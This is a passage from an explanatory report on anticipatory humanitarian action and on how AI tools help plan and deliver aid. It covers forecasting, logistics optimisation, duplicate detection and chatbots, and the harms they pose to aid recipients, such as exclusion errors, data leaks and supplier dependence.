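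The paid households had slightly more schooling than the other group, and Pople and colleagues had no data on either group's income or assets before the flood. When they looked only at people without schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

A bigger limitation, for anyone interested in forecasting, is that the study compares early cash with no cash, not with the same cash a month later. Pople and colleagues found little systematic difference in results by payment date, even for households paid on 30 July, when the water had already peaked in many villages. The study is therefore good evidence that cash around the time of a flood helps, but weaker evidence that paying it earlier helps more. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60 per cent of the unpaid households had received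 any warning, and unexpected money from an aid agency is a fairly strong sign that a flood is coming.

In the trial, the World Food Programme aimed to help 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. Only households with an active account at the one payment company it used could receive money. Adding a second company might have helped it pay the others, which a better flood model would not have done.

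### How much aid money moves early

Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of frameworks rose by 70 per cent in a year, from 154 to 262. A framework is a standing agreement that contains a trigger, a plan and a budget. Funding has not grown in the same way. The table combines this count with Anticipation Hub's figures from the year before and figures from Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*, a report on humanitarian funding.

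| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times agencies activated a framework | 47 | 98 | 121 | 146 |
| Money released | $55 million | $198 million | $110.7 million | almost $120 million |
| Money agreed in advance | $158 million | $305 million | $248 million | no figure |

Part of the increase in 2023 came from wider data collection. Money agreed in advance still made up only 0.7 per cent of international humanitarian aid that year, up from 0.4 per cent, although Development Initiatives estimates that about a fifth of needs arise from highly predictable shocks.

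Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* gives UN totals of $37 billion for 2024 and $20.5 billion for 2025. The money released early was therefore about 0.3 per cent of all humanitarian funding in 2024 and 0.6 per cent in 2025. The share appears to have doubled almost entirely because total funding collapsed, and the true 2025 share is probably a little lower because that year's total dates from before the year ended. IECAH's *Trends in international humanitarian funding* (2026) counts anticipatory action among the reforms that have stalled or gone backwards, which is more consistent with the funding figures than with the number of frameworks.

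The funding also depends heavily on donors that are cutting back. Germany and the European Union were the largest contributors among the donors that gave the Anticipation Hub data, and Germany and the United States account for nearly nine in ten of the dollars cut from humanitarian aid in 2025, according to Knowledge4Policy. Most frameworks cover floods, droughts and storms, but most people who need aid live in fragile places and war zones, according to *Anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected settings* (2025), a briefing on the UN's ReliefWeb site.

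### What it would be worth to prevent a war

No gauge can measure an approaching war as it would a rising river, and no standard payment makes people safe from it. The remedy is political, such as a deal over land, a mediator or jobs for young men who might otherwise join a militia. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence. The return is up to $103 in high-risk countries that have seen recent violence, and $27 in those already in heavy fighting. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16.

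The estimate starts from a forecasting model that draws on nearly six million news articles. Mueller and colleagues use its forecasts to sort countries into twelve stages of risk and calculate how often countries move between them. A country at very low risk has a 97 per cent chance of staying there the next quarter. A country in heavy fighting has to pass through the high-risk stages before it can return there, and it may fall back into war on the way. Preventing a first war therefore also prevents some later ones, which is why the returns are so large.

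This model includes a policymaker who can pay at any time to make bad moves slightly less likely and good moves slightly more likely. In the middle scenario, which gives the figures above, the policy works in 5 per cent of cases and costs $3 per person a year plus $40,000 for each death expected at that stage. The damage from war includes lost national income, emergency aid, $900,000 for each life lost and $100 for each refugee. The returns already allow for money spent on crises that would never have happened, so a threshold like 3.4 doesn't need to be applied again.

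In the rule's terms, s is very small and L is very large. The case for acting then depends on s being above zero, which the model assumes without naming a policy. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they want to illustrate the benefits of acting early, not to value particular measures. They also assume that a government can start a policy within three months of a forecast, which is optimistic for most ministries. The returns are much lower if losses to national income are left out. If, in addition, policies work in only 2 per cent of cases and late intervention costs more, acting pays for itself in four of the twelve stages.

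They offer some evidence that economic policy can reduce violence. In their comparison of similar countries, large unexpected improvements in a government's budget balance led to 9 per cent fewer conflict deaths, and IMF programmes lowered the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. (One of the four economists works at the IMF, which has an interest in the second finding.) But cuts in public spending raised the risk, so a badly chosen measure can make s negative. I would not quote the $103 to a finance minister as a forecast, but the case for trying cheap measures before violence starts holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, as long as the measures do some good.

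### Four months of warning before the invasion of Ukraine

Months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain had a specific warning that turned out to be right, which early-warning offices usually lack. *The Phone Call* (2026), an investigation in the Taipei Times based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes what happened to that warning. The CIA and MI6 sent their assessments to Kyiv at the end of October 2021. In mid-November, the heads of NATO's intelligence services heard the same case in Brussels, and most of them doubted it.

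France's ambassador in Kyiv recalled that the French had the same information about the Russian troops as the Americans but disagreed with them about what Putin was thinking. European services estimated that if even a tenth of Ukrainians resisted, the force at the border would face 4 million people, far too many for its size, so they concluded that Putin would not invade. The plan was as bad as they thought, but he went ahead anyway. Some officials also remembered the false intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Americans often hid the origin of their best evidence to protect sources, so allies had to take it on trust.

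An AI forecaster with an excellent record might meet the same response, because a probability of 80 per cent doesn't show the reasons behind it. But if the system works from public evidence, its users can at least show that evidence to a doubtful ally, which the CIA often could not do.

The rule helps explain what each government did. President Zelenskiy thought a full invasion unlikely and an alarm very damaging, since panic might wreck the economy and bring the country down without a shot being fired. In January he told Ukrainians not to rush out for food and matches. Washington rightly thought an invasion very likely (p), but it expected Russia to win quickly and so badly underestimated how much weapons could save (s). In November the Pentagon refused the Ukrainian defence minister's request for more and better arms. He later compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who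 gets pity but no expensive medicine.

Without martial law, Ukraine's army could not legally move large forces. On the last evening before the invasion, its generals laid mines off Odesa and moved some units anyway, knowing they might face trial if no invasion came. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the army, says martial law should have come in January, or in February at the latest. A general in military intelligence disagrees, believing that an early alarm would have sent millions fleeing and that the country would probably have fallen. Disbelief clearly delayed preparation, but it is uncertain how much an earlier alarm would have saved.

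The warning could also affect the crisis itself. Some officials in Brussels feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to deter. The Americans and British published intelligence to disrupt Russia's plans in advance, but each predicted date that passed without an attack gave critics a reason to doubt them. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, raises this "boy who cried wolf" problem. Individual analysts face it too. Huw Dylan, a historian of intelligence, told the Taipei Times that analysts who predict a momentous event have more to answer for if it doesn't happen, so scepticism is safer for their careers.

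### When a warning changes what happens next

An earlier scare shows how hard it can be to judge such warnings. In April 2021 American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on the 21st to make the case for military action. President Biden phoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and a day later Russia announced the end of its exercises at the border. The episode could count as a false alarm, a successful act of prevention, or an early warning of the war that came ten months later. The summit offer seemed to have worked at the time, but in hindsight it looks more like it postponed the war.

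Successful prevention can make a good forecaster look inaccurate, however many forecasts are scored. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 districts a 70 per cent chance of violence if nobody intervenes. Mediators then go to all of them and halve the risk, so violence breaks out in 35 districts instead of 70. The forecaster's Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.35. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. If engineers then retrain the model on these records, it will learn to underestimate the risk of violence without intervention, and it could stop issuing warnings that save lives.

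Flood forecasters mostly avoid this problem, because sending cash to a village doesn't lower the river, and anyone can check the gauge afterwards. An office that warns of conflict needs better records. It can log each forecast before anyone responds, note who did what, and estimate the probability of conflict both with and without action. If there is only enough money to help half of the districts above the threshold, choosing them by lot would give a fair comparison without withholding any help the budget could have covered.

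A warning can also reach the people who pose the danger. Mueller and colleagues note that the risk of conflict sometimes comes from within the government itself. For a ruler who fears losing power, L is the loss of office, and the easiest way to avoid it may be to arrest the organisers before a march. Conflict event data cover protests as well as battles, which makes this easy to attempt. If the arrests prevent the march, the ruler can claim that the warning worked. If they set off an uprising, the forecast will look accurate, even though acting on it caused the violence.

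A private warning to the national government avoids panic but leaves villagers dependent on a government that may be planning the attack. A public warning lets villagers prepare, but it may also lead each side to arm before the other does. An early-warning office can reduce the danger by forecasting deaths but not peaceful protest, publishing risks for whole regions, and giving village-level forecasts only to people with a record of protecting the residents.

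## How does AI help to plan and deliver aid?

Once an agency decides to act, its staff have to estimate how many people need help, find them, choose what to send, deliver it and check that it arrived. Software now helps with each of these tasks. Most of it uses older, narrow methods: statistical models, image-recognition networks and mathematical optimisation, which planners have used since the mid-twentieth century. Language models are mostly used for the related desk work.

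### Estimating need

Aid agencies grade hunger in five phases, from minimal to famine, and count phase 3 or worse as a crisis. Two systems publish these grades by district. In the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), experts weigh the evidence and agree on a phase. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) relies on its analysts' scenarios. Each covers fewer than 60 countries at irregular intervals, so agencies use models to fill the gaps and forecast hunger.

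The World Food Programme (WFP) runs a public website, HungerMap Live, that combines data on food, weather, prices and conflict and estimates hunger where surveys are missing. A version released in April 2026 also forecasts where hunger will get worse. *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026) reports that the map helped staff spot the district of Burhakaba early, and that WFP then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. This is the agency's own account of one success, with no comparison to districts where staff worked without the map. WFP reaches only one in ten Somalis in need, so the map mainly helps it decide whom to help first.

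Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. They used monthly data from 80 countries to forecast whether a district would be in crisis three, six or nine months later. Several of their models combine many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether rainfall was below a certain level. Another, TabPFN, is a newer kind of neural network that is already trained on a huge number of tables and can read only tables.

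In districts that moved in or out of crisis during the period, TabPFN scored 0.87 when predicting the IPC's grades and 0.84 when predicting FEWS NET's, on a measure close to the average precision used for conflict forecasts. Its Brier scores, 0.16 and 0.14, were clearly better than those of a forecast that nothing would change. Accuracy held up at nine months. Models that tolerate missing data lost no more than 7 points of accuracy when a district's earlier grades were left out, which is useful where surveys have lapsed.

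High scores are easier to get where crises are common, though, because on this measure a random ranking's score is roughly the share of cases that are crises. In Afghanistan the model scored 0.963 on the IPC's grades, but 90.7 per cent of the cases were crises, so chance would give about 0.907. On FEWS NET's grades it scored 0.404, which is further above chance, at 0.293. Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast when a district would fall into crisis and when it would reach phase 4. Both events were so rare in the data that the forecasts were poor, and the team dropped them. Models of armed conflict also predict new outbreaks poorly, for the same reason.

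A good forecast may also point to the wrong remedy, because the inputs that best predict a crisis may not cause it. The level of food prices was the models' most useful input, but Machefer and colleagues found no detectable effect of it on the chance of a crisis three months later. Outbreaks of fighting were the least useful input, yet an unusually violent month raised the chance of a crisis by 1.7 percentage points when measured with ACLED's data and by 4.9 points with Uppsala's. WFP's mapping chief in Somalia told Steinberg that the new HungerMap helps explain why conditions are deteriorating. If such an explanation lists only the inputs that changed the forecast, staff should treat it as a clue and ask people in the district what is causing the deterioration.

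### Finding people

UNHCR has tried for years to forecast where displaced people will arrive. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (2022) describes the fullest public test, the agency's Project Jetson in Somalia. The team trained models on monthly arrivals in 18 regions, along with data on conflict, prices, rainfall and rivers. They tested the models on 2019 and most of 2020, and compared them with a simple baseline forecast, the average of all past arrivals.

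| Typical error, in people per region and month | One month ahead | Three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past months | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Best machine-learning model (a small neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Network designed for sequences | 6,555 | 7,195 |

The best model's error was 2 per cent lower than that of the average of past arrivals at one month, but higher at three months. All of these errors were about twice the mean number of arrivals, 3,255. The sequence network had an error of only 1,377 on the months it trained on, so it had largely memorised them. None of the models predicted the full size of the sudden surges, the largest of which brought 76,267 people to one region in a month. The team kept working on machine learning because a past average cannot predict a surge.

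Machine learning did better in *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen* (2018), where it beat forecasts based on past averages and on the previous month's figure, though it still missed some spikes. Those simple forecasts may have been easier to beat than the ones used for Somalia, where the team tried 70 simple rules before choosing which to compare with machine learning. The Somalia records were also a problem, because a month with no recorded arrivals could mean that nobody came or that no observer could get there safely. One region, Sanaag, had no usable figure for 53 per cent of months.

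Some newer systems use one forecast as an input to another. IOM's *Movement Projections Overview* (2024), from the UN's migration agency, describes a model that uses ACLED's forecast of conflict events and a seasonal climate outlook to project the number of displaced people three months ahead. If the conflict forecast misses an outbreak, the displacement forecast will probably miss the displacement it causes. UNHCR's *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026) still describes the agency's forecasting projects as pilots. One, in Ukraine, uses an agent-based model (unrelated to AI agents), which simulates many people who each follow simple rules about when to go home.

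After people have fled, agencies can try to use mobile phone data to see where they went. A phone network records which mast each phone is using, so if thousands of phones disconnect from masts in one town and reappear along the road north, their owners probably went that way. DISHA, a UN initiative with partners such as Google and McKinsey, analyses anonymised phone data in this way, according to an AFP report in Dawn in July 2026. The method misses people without phones and stops working where the masts lose power.

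DISHA also maps damage by comparing satellite images taken before and after a disaster. Such systems usually use a neural network trained on buildings that people labeled as intact or destroyed. The UN Development Programme's *5 ways AI can help crisis response around the world* describes a similar tool, RAPIDA, which also uses social media posts and the brightness of towns at night. After the earthquake in Herat, Afghanistan, it helped the agency narrow down which places to inspect in person. Cars visible in satellite images may help indicate where people have gone, which building damage doesn't show. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2025) cites a study that used car counts to estimate displacement in Ukraine.

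A common problem in registering people for aid is that one person appears twice, because a family moved or a clerk spelled a name differently. WFP's *Every meal counts* describes a program that compares names and photographs to find these duplicates. Face-matching programs of this kind turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same face give similar lists. When two records look like the same person, the program flags them, and a staff member checks them and decides. A wrong match could leave someone without food. WFP has deployed the program, which is a recognition system rather than a language model, in Mali and piloted it in seven other countries.

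### Choosing what to send, and by which road

WFP's Optimus helps choose food for aid, using mathematical models to compare ration baskets, suppliers and delivery networks and search for the cheapest combination that still provides enough energy and nutrients. SCOUT does similar work earlier in the supply chain, planning where to buy and store food and when to ship it. WFP calls SCOUT "optimization AI", but much of this work is mathematical optimization, a field far older than language models.

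Two ports, A and B, hold 60 and 40 tonnes of food. Two camps, X and Y, need 50 tonnes each.

| Cost per tonne | To camp X | To camp Y |
|---|---|---|
| From port A (60 tonnes) | $100 | $200 |
| From port B (40 tonnes) | $150 | $120 |

Let *x* be the number of tonnes that go from A to X. To fill both camps, A must send its other 60 − *x* tonnes to Y, and B must send 50 − *x* to X and *x* − 10 to Y. The total cost in dollars is

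100*x* + 200(60 − *x*) + 150(50 − *x*) + 120(*x* − 10) = 18,300 − 130*x*

Every extra tonne sent from A to X therefore saves $130. Camp X needs only 50 tonnes, so the cheapest plan sends 50 from A to X, 10 from A to Y and 40 from B to Y, for $11,800. An experienced dispatcher could find this plan without a computer by filling the cheapest road first and then the next cheapest. That shortcut can fail with dozens of ports, hundreds of depots and food that spoils, so a solver is useful in those cases.

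Now suppose a militia closes the road from A to X. Camp X can then get food only from B, which has 40 tonnes, so no solver can find a plan that delivers more than that to X. If A supplies all of Y, B can send all 40 tonnes to X. This plan costs $16,000 and leaves 10 tonnes in port A.

If the planners haven't heard about the road closure, they will follow the $11,800 plan. Y gets its 50 tonnes, another 50 tonnes stop at the roadblock, and X gets nothing. Turning the trucks round won't help X, because port B has already sent everything to Y. Knowing about the closure would let the planners get 40 tonnes to X, while calculating the best plan with all roads open saves at most $5,200.

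That figure is the difference in cost between the cheapest and the most expensive way of filling both camps. The most expensive plan sends 40 tonnes from B to X, 50 from A to Y and the last 10 from A to X, at a cost of $17,000. It is also the safest, because X gets at least 40 tonnes even if the road from A closes. If the chance of a closure is 20 per cent, the extra $5,200 is worth paying whenever losing those 40 tonnes would do more than $26,000 of harm. At half a kilo per person per day, 40 tonnes feed 80,000 people for a day, so the threshold is about 33 cents of harm per person. If a driver phones to confirm that the road is open, planners can use the cheapest plan and save the $5,200.

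News about roads usually comes as a driver's voice message, a radio bulletin or a paragraph in a partner's weekly report. Someone has to turn it into an entry such as "A to X, closed since Tuesday" before a solver can use it. A language model could do this for thousands of messages in several languages, mark those that are old or contradict each other, and draft a question to the nearest driver. It should then pass the entries to the solver instead of doing the calculations itself, because the solver's answer is exact.

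Reading field reports seems to be the most useful thing a frontier system could add to aid logistics, and WFP's main planning tools don't appear to do it. WFP's *Strategic Evaluation of WFP's Supply Chain Strategic Roadmap* (2025), a review by an outside team, lists seven platforms for planning and tracking and describes none of them as reading field reports. The danger is that a report may be false. If planners wrongly believe that the road is closed, they pay $4,200 more and X gets 10 tonnes less. An armed group could plant such a report to keep food away from a camp, so a dispatcher should speak to someone on the road before diverting a convoy.

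### The last stretch

Some roads are open but too dangerous for a driver. WFP already uses the Sherp, an amphibious truck made in Ukraine that can climb obstacles a metre high, in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda. After losing several drivers, WFP asked the German Aerospace Center to make a version that a person can steer from a shipping container in a safe place. AI helps process data from the truck's cameras and sensors. Engineers have tested it in Germany, and field tests in Uganda are due in 2028, according to Dawn. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project, says the truck could drive itself but that no algorithm could safely handle a crowd of desperately hungry people around it.

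WFP checks whether food has arrived using an electronic logbook that dates from 2014 and involves no AI. An app extends the logbook to the partner organisations that hand out the food, so their staff can confirm each delivery on a phone. WFP began piloting the app in 2023, and fewer than half of the partners had adopted it, according to the evaluation. Losses after food reaches the destination country are generally below 1 per cent worldwide, and fewer than five countries account for 80 to 93 per cent of them each year. Better tracking would therefore matter most in a few war zones, where it is probably hardest to get partners to use it.

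### Desk work for language models

*How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* (2026) reports that the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large charity, uses AI in 20 projects. The IRC's most informative test concerns Signpost, a service that answers displaced people's questions, such as where to find help. Annan's *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026) describes six months of trials in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored an AI assistant's draft answers for safety, attention to the client and sensitivity to trauma, and the share that passed rose from 52 to 77 per cent. Because almost one answer in four still failed, a person checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

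Annan, the IRC's research chief, has an interest in the charity's reputation, but the account is more believable because it includes a 23 per cent failure rate. Other agencies use language models for similar work. UNHCR is piloting a tool that searches refugee law in more than 200 countries and territories, and UNDP has a chatbot that helps staff write project documents. At WFP, AI takes minutes to draft press releases that used to take days, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*. Whether any of these tools counts as frontier AI depends on the model it runs on.

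The IRC also runs aprendIA, an AI mentor for teachers on WhatsApp. Annan expects it to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026, at a cost of about 20 cents per child, but this doesn't show that the children learn more. Hindustan Times' *Feel-good vs do-good AI* reports a warning from Iqbal Dhaliwal, who heads the research network J-PAL, that use doesn't prove benefit. In a study of a chatbot for small businesses in Kenya, 85 per cent of the owners used it, but their profits and revenue did not seem to rise.

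### How much money has AI saved?

Almost all the published figures come from the agencies that run the tools.

| Tool | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | $6.2 million saved by the end of 2025 | WFP's own count |
| SCOUT, used worldwide | More than $25 million a year | WFP's projection |
| Optimus | $50 million saved, 20 countries | WFP's claim, in an interview |
| Duplicate records, Mali | $431,000 saved in six months | WFP's own count |
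| Duplicate records, all countries | At least $4.7 million in 2026 | WFP's projection |
| Vaccination routes, IRC | 25 per cent less per child | Annan's projection, before field pilots |
| Signpost | Staff about 70 per cent faster | Staff's own reports |

The Optimus figure comes from Devex's *How the World Food Programme is using AI*. Even the SCOUT total is a little uncertain, since WFP's page on the project says the savings took two years, while WFP's *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance* says 18 months.

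A saving is the difference between what WFP spent and what it would have spent without the tool, and nobody can observe the second number. The outside evaluators concluded that several platforms were too new for comprehensive evidence of savings. They found that the cost of moving a tonne of food had risen by about $20 on average, mostly because more of the food was going to war zones, so the increase is little evidence for or against the tools. Conditions in each country influenced that cost more than anything WFP controls. The evaluators also found that food cost less when WFP bought it ahead of need through a special fund. SCOUT helps to time such purchases, so it may have contributed to the lower cost.

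The savings reported for Building Blocks, a shared record that lets agencies see who has already received aid, show how imprecise such counts can be. The system uses a blockchain, not AI. The evaluation puts its savings in Ukraine at $67 million, citing a group led by WFP. WFP Innovation Accelerator's *2025 Highlights* gives $270 million, and allAfrica's *The Juggling of Aid* reports $337 million. The periods may differ, but a fivefold gap suggests that the figures also measure different things.

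WFP could get better evidence cheaply by having planners follow SCOUT's plan for a randomly chosen half of its next purchases and their own plan for the other half. Someone outside the team would then compare the costs.

Even if every claim is right, the savings are small compared with the need. SCOUT's projected saving of $25 million a year is about a quarter of one per cent of the $9.8 billion that WFP received in 2024. It would cover about an eighth of the extra $192 million that the Somalia office needed between August 2026 and January 2027. The time saved may matter more. WFP says that SCOUT cuts emergency planning from two weeks to one day, and that in 2023 its quick replanning helped avoid a month-long break in nutrition aid for 270,000 people.

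### Could AI replace a tenth of the work?

Mukesh Kapila, a former head of the UN's operations in Sudan, has tried to estimate how much aid work AI could take over. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, reckons that 40 per cent of the effort happens in offices and 60 per cent is physical. AI has made some industries about 25 per cent more efficient. If it does the same for the office part and nothing for the rest, it replaces

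0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

or a tenth of the total.

The result depends heavily on the 25 per cent, which comes from other industries. If Signpost's staff work 70 per cent faster, each answer takes 41 per cent less time, and the same gain across all office work would replace about 16 per cent of the total. But answering questions suits language models unusually well, unlike negotiating with a governor's office. A lack of training will also hold the figure down for a while. WFP's chief data officer told Mukherjee that only about 3.5 per cent of humanitarian staff have expert knowledge of AI. A tenth is a reasonable guess for now, though probably too low for an agency whose staff mostly work at desks.

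Kapila's calculation also leaves out physical work that better planning makes unnecessary. In the two-port example, the cheapest plan costs 31 per cent less than the most expensive one, and much of a real saving like that would come from fewer long truck journeys. A count of replaced effort would not include this saving, because no office worker's job changes.

If AI did a tenth of the work, that would not make up for the staff that agencies have lost. UNHCR's remaining 12,000 or so workers could then do what used to take about 13,300. On Kapila's figures, AI would have to do all of the office work for them to match the nearly 20,000 workers of 2024.

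## How can AI harm the people aid is meant to reach?

AI tools often save agencies time or money by helping them make decisions about people, such as whose record is a duplicate or which message is urgent. If a decision is wrong, a family can lose a month of food. Even when the decision is right, the data used to make it can endanger people.

Aid agencies judge such risks by the four humanitarian principles. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs and respecting people's dignity. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, whatever their nationality, religion or politics. Neutrality means taking no side in the fighting, and independence means making decisions that don't serve someone else's political, military or commercial aims.

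An AI tool can breach the humanitarian principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence without anyone intending it. *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) quotes an expert who fears for the principle of humanity when a virtual assistant replaces the person who used to answer. A briefing paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Humanitarian Principles and Ethical Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes risks to the other three. Face recognition fails unusually often on Black women, so relying on it could deny aid to some groups more than others, which would not be impartial. A hidden bias towards one region threatens neutrality, as does using software that an army also uses. Reliance on a technology company threatens independence because the company may gain influence over the agency's decisions.

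### Two hundred people without food

If a program wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the 10,000 people eligible for food in a camp, these errors of exclusion cut off 200 people. Errors of inclusion are the opposite, such as giving a ration to someone who isn't eligible or a second ration to someone who registered twice.

The harm from a wrongful rejection depends on how fast the person can get it corrected. If a program wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 people and each correction takes 30 days, they lose 6,000 days of food between them. A less accurate program might wrongly reject 500, but if a clerk at the food counter can fix each error within two days, they lose at most 1,000 days. A family can also borrow food for two days much more easily than for thirty.

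An average error rate can hide discrimination. If 1,000 of 10,000 aid recipients belong to a minority whose faces a recognition program reads badly, the program might wrongly reject 110 of them and 90 of the other 9,000. The overall error rate would be 2 per cent, but it would be 11 per cent for the minority and 1 per cent for everyone else.

The number of duplicates on the list matters too. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of the duplicate records and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 10,000 real people.

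| | 500 duplicates on the list | 100 duplicates on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Real people wrongly flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 31% | 69% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns, but most of its flags are wrong when the list already has few duplicates. An agency that reruns it on the same list will therefore find fewer duplicates each time, but false matches will recur unless staff record the ones they have cleared. WFP has a staff member check each match, which should prevent most wrong removals if that person has enough time.

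The savings that WFP reports from removing duplicates do not help identify these errors, because removing a real person by mistake would save just as much per ration and increase the reported total.

A simple payment rule can exclude more people than a faulty computer program would. In the Bangladesh flood trial, a rule applied without AI excluded about 38 per cent of the households that WFP had reached by phone. They got nothing because they had no active account at the one payment company WFP used.

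### When a government or a hacker gets the data

Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of faces. They help tell people apart because a person can't easily change them, which also makes a leak hard to repair.

The best-documented case concerns the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. From 2018, UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered hundreds of thousands of them in refugee camps and gave each a card needed for aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who might return. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees for *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), and 23 said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The other refugee was asked about sharing the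 data but felt unable to refuse without losing the card.

After leaving the centre, one man found that his printed receipt had a "yes" beside the question about Myanmar, which nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one of them later learned they were on lists of people cleared for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings.

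UNHCR denies wrongdoing and says that staff explained the purposes, that the vast majority of refugees agreed, and that it put no Rohingya at risk. The 24 refugees interviewed are not a representative sample, since 21 of them were among the 5 per cent whom Myanmar cleared (about 42,000 of the 830,000 people). Their interviews therefore can't establish how many refugees gave real consent. But the evidence of the English-only receipt doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and UNHCR staff acknowledged that they had not carried out the full impact assessment that the agency's own policy requires.

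The account describes no AI tool, and the thumbprint images that Myanmar received were not digital. But AI could make such records more dangerous later. A government with an old photograph can scan it and use a face-matching program to look for that person in checkpoint footage. People who agreed to be photographed in 2018 could not have known what software would be able to do with their pictures ten years later.

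Hackers can also steal an agency's data. On 14 May 2026 intruders got into the app people in Gaza use to register for food and cash from WFP. *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households* (Bir, 2026) reports that the exposed data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations. Gaza has roughly two million people, so 600,000 households must be most of the population. According to an anonymous whistleblower, an independent expert had warned the agency about weaknesses in the app two days before the breach. WFP told the families on 31 May, 17 days after it happened, and then suspended the app while it investigated, according to The Record. This was an ordinary hack, but AI tools give agencies a reason to collect more of this kind of data and keep it in one place.

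### A supplier that also serves armies

WFP runs much of its supply chain on DOTS, a system built on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that received early funding from the CIA's investment arm. When WFP announced the partnership in 2019, it argued that even small efficiencies would bring dramatic savings in an operation that fed some 90 million people. Palantir also makes Maven, which the American military uses to identify targets, and it has partnered with Israel's defence ministry since January 2024.

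Acento's *la ONU renueva su contrato con Palantir a pesar de las dudas*, a Spanish version of an investigation by the news outlets France 24 and PassBlue, describes a leaked internal WFP audit from August 2025. The auditors rated the handling of privacy and other risks as a high-priority problem. They found that WFP was still investing heavily in DOTS but had no clear plan for leaving it and no precise estimate of what leaving would cost. WFP still chose to renew its agreement with Palantir for five years on much the same terms. An agency that can't leave a supplier has little power to refuse a price rise or a change of terms. Palantir, as an American company, might also have to obey a US government order to cut off the service.

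Critics and WFP disagree about what data the system holds. Global Digital Justice Forum's *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), an open letter from campaign groups, quotes a WFP director as saying that no personal data about aid recipients pass through Palantir's software, but responds that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used with SCOPE, WFP's database of recipients. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* says the data include recipients "in aggregate form", meaning totals without names.

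WFP's statement and Privacy International's could both be true, but totals can also be dangerous. If an entry shows that a convoy is taking 40 tonnes to a camp, anyone who sees it can work out roughly how many people live there and which road is open. A force that wants to starve a district could use that information without knowing anyone's name. The open letter concedes that there is no proof of any such misuse.

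The contract isn't public. A person familiar with it told France 24 and PassBlue that it bars Palantir from keeping raw data but lets the company use data to improve the system's performance, which might cover training its algorithms. Palantir says it doesn't train its models on customers' data. Juan Sebastián Pinto, a former employee, said the company can benefit less directly by developing an application while working with one customer's data and then selling it to another, including for military use.

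For an aid agency, appearing neutral matters almost as much as being neutral. Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* cites three unnamed diplomatic sources who say that Palantir has a permanent desk at an American-led military centre in Israel and tracks aid convoys there. Patel and Bennett (2026), in *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War*, accept that the controversy does not prove that WFP's logistics staff secretly helped to find targets. But fighters at a checkpoint may turn a convoy back merely because they have heard that the aid agency uses the same company as the enemy's air force.

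Ending one contract wouldn't fix WFP's weak oversight of its suppliers. In 2019 WFP auditors found no effective programme for managing suppliers' privacy and security, and a later audit found progress but still no comprehensive framework.

### Wrong answers and false messages

A language model writes whatever text is likely to follow, so it can give a convincing address for a clinic that has closed or never existed. The best measurement of this risk in aid comes from the IRC's Signpost trials. At the end of the trials, almost a quarter of the model's draft answers still failed to meet the staff's standards. Some of those answers may have been accurate, because staff also scored sensitivity to trauma.

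Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may not find out until it is too late, for example after missing a deadline for an asylum claim, whereas people who lose their rations notice at once and can complain. Spencer adds that badly deployed chatbots can reduce trust in an agency and, at worst, break privacy law.

False content can also come from outside aid agencies. During the war in Syria, Russian and Syrian state media accused the White Helmets, volunteers who dug people out of bombed buildings, of staging rescues and working with terrorists. People ran that campaign, which began years before today's text and video generators existed. AI makes such material cheaper to produce in any language. With the kind of data that leaked in Gaza, a forger could also pose as the agency, write to each family by name and send them to the wrong place.

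### Nearly everyone uses AI, and few have rules for it

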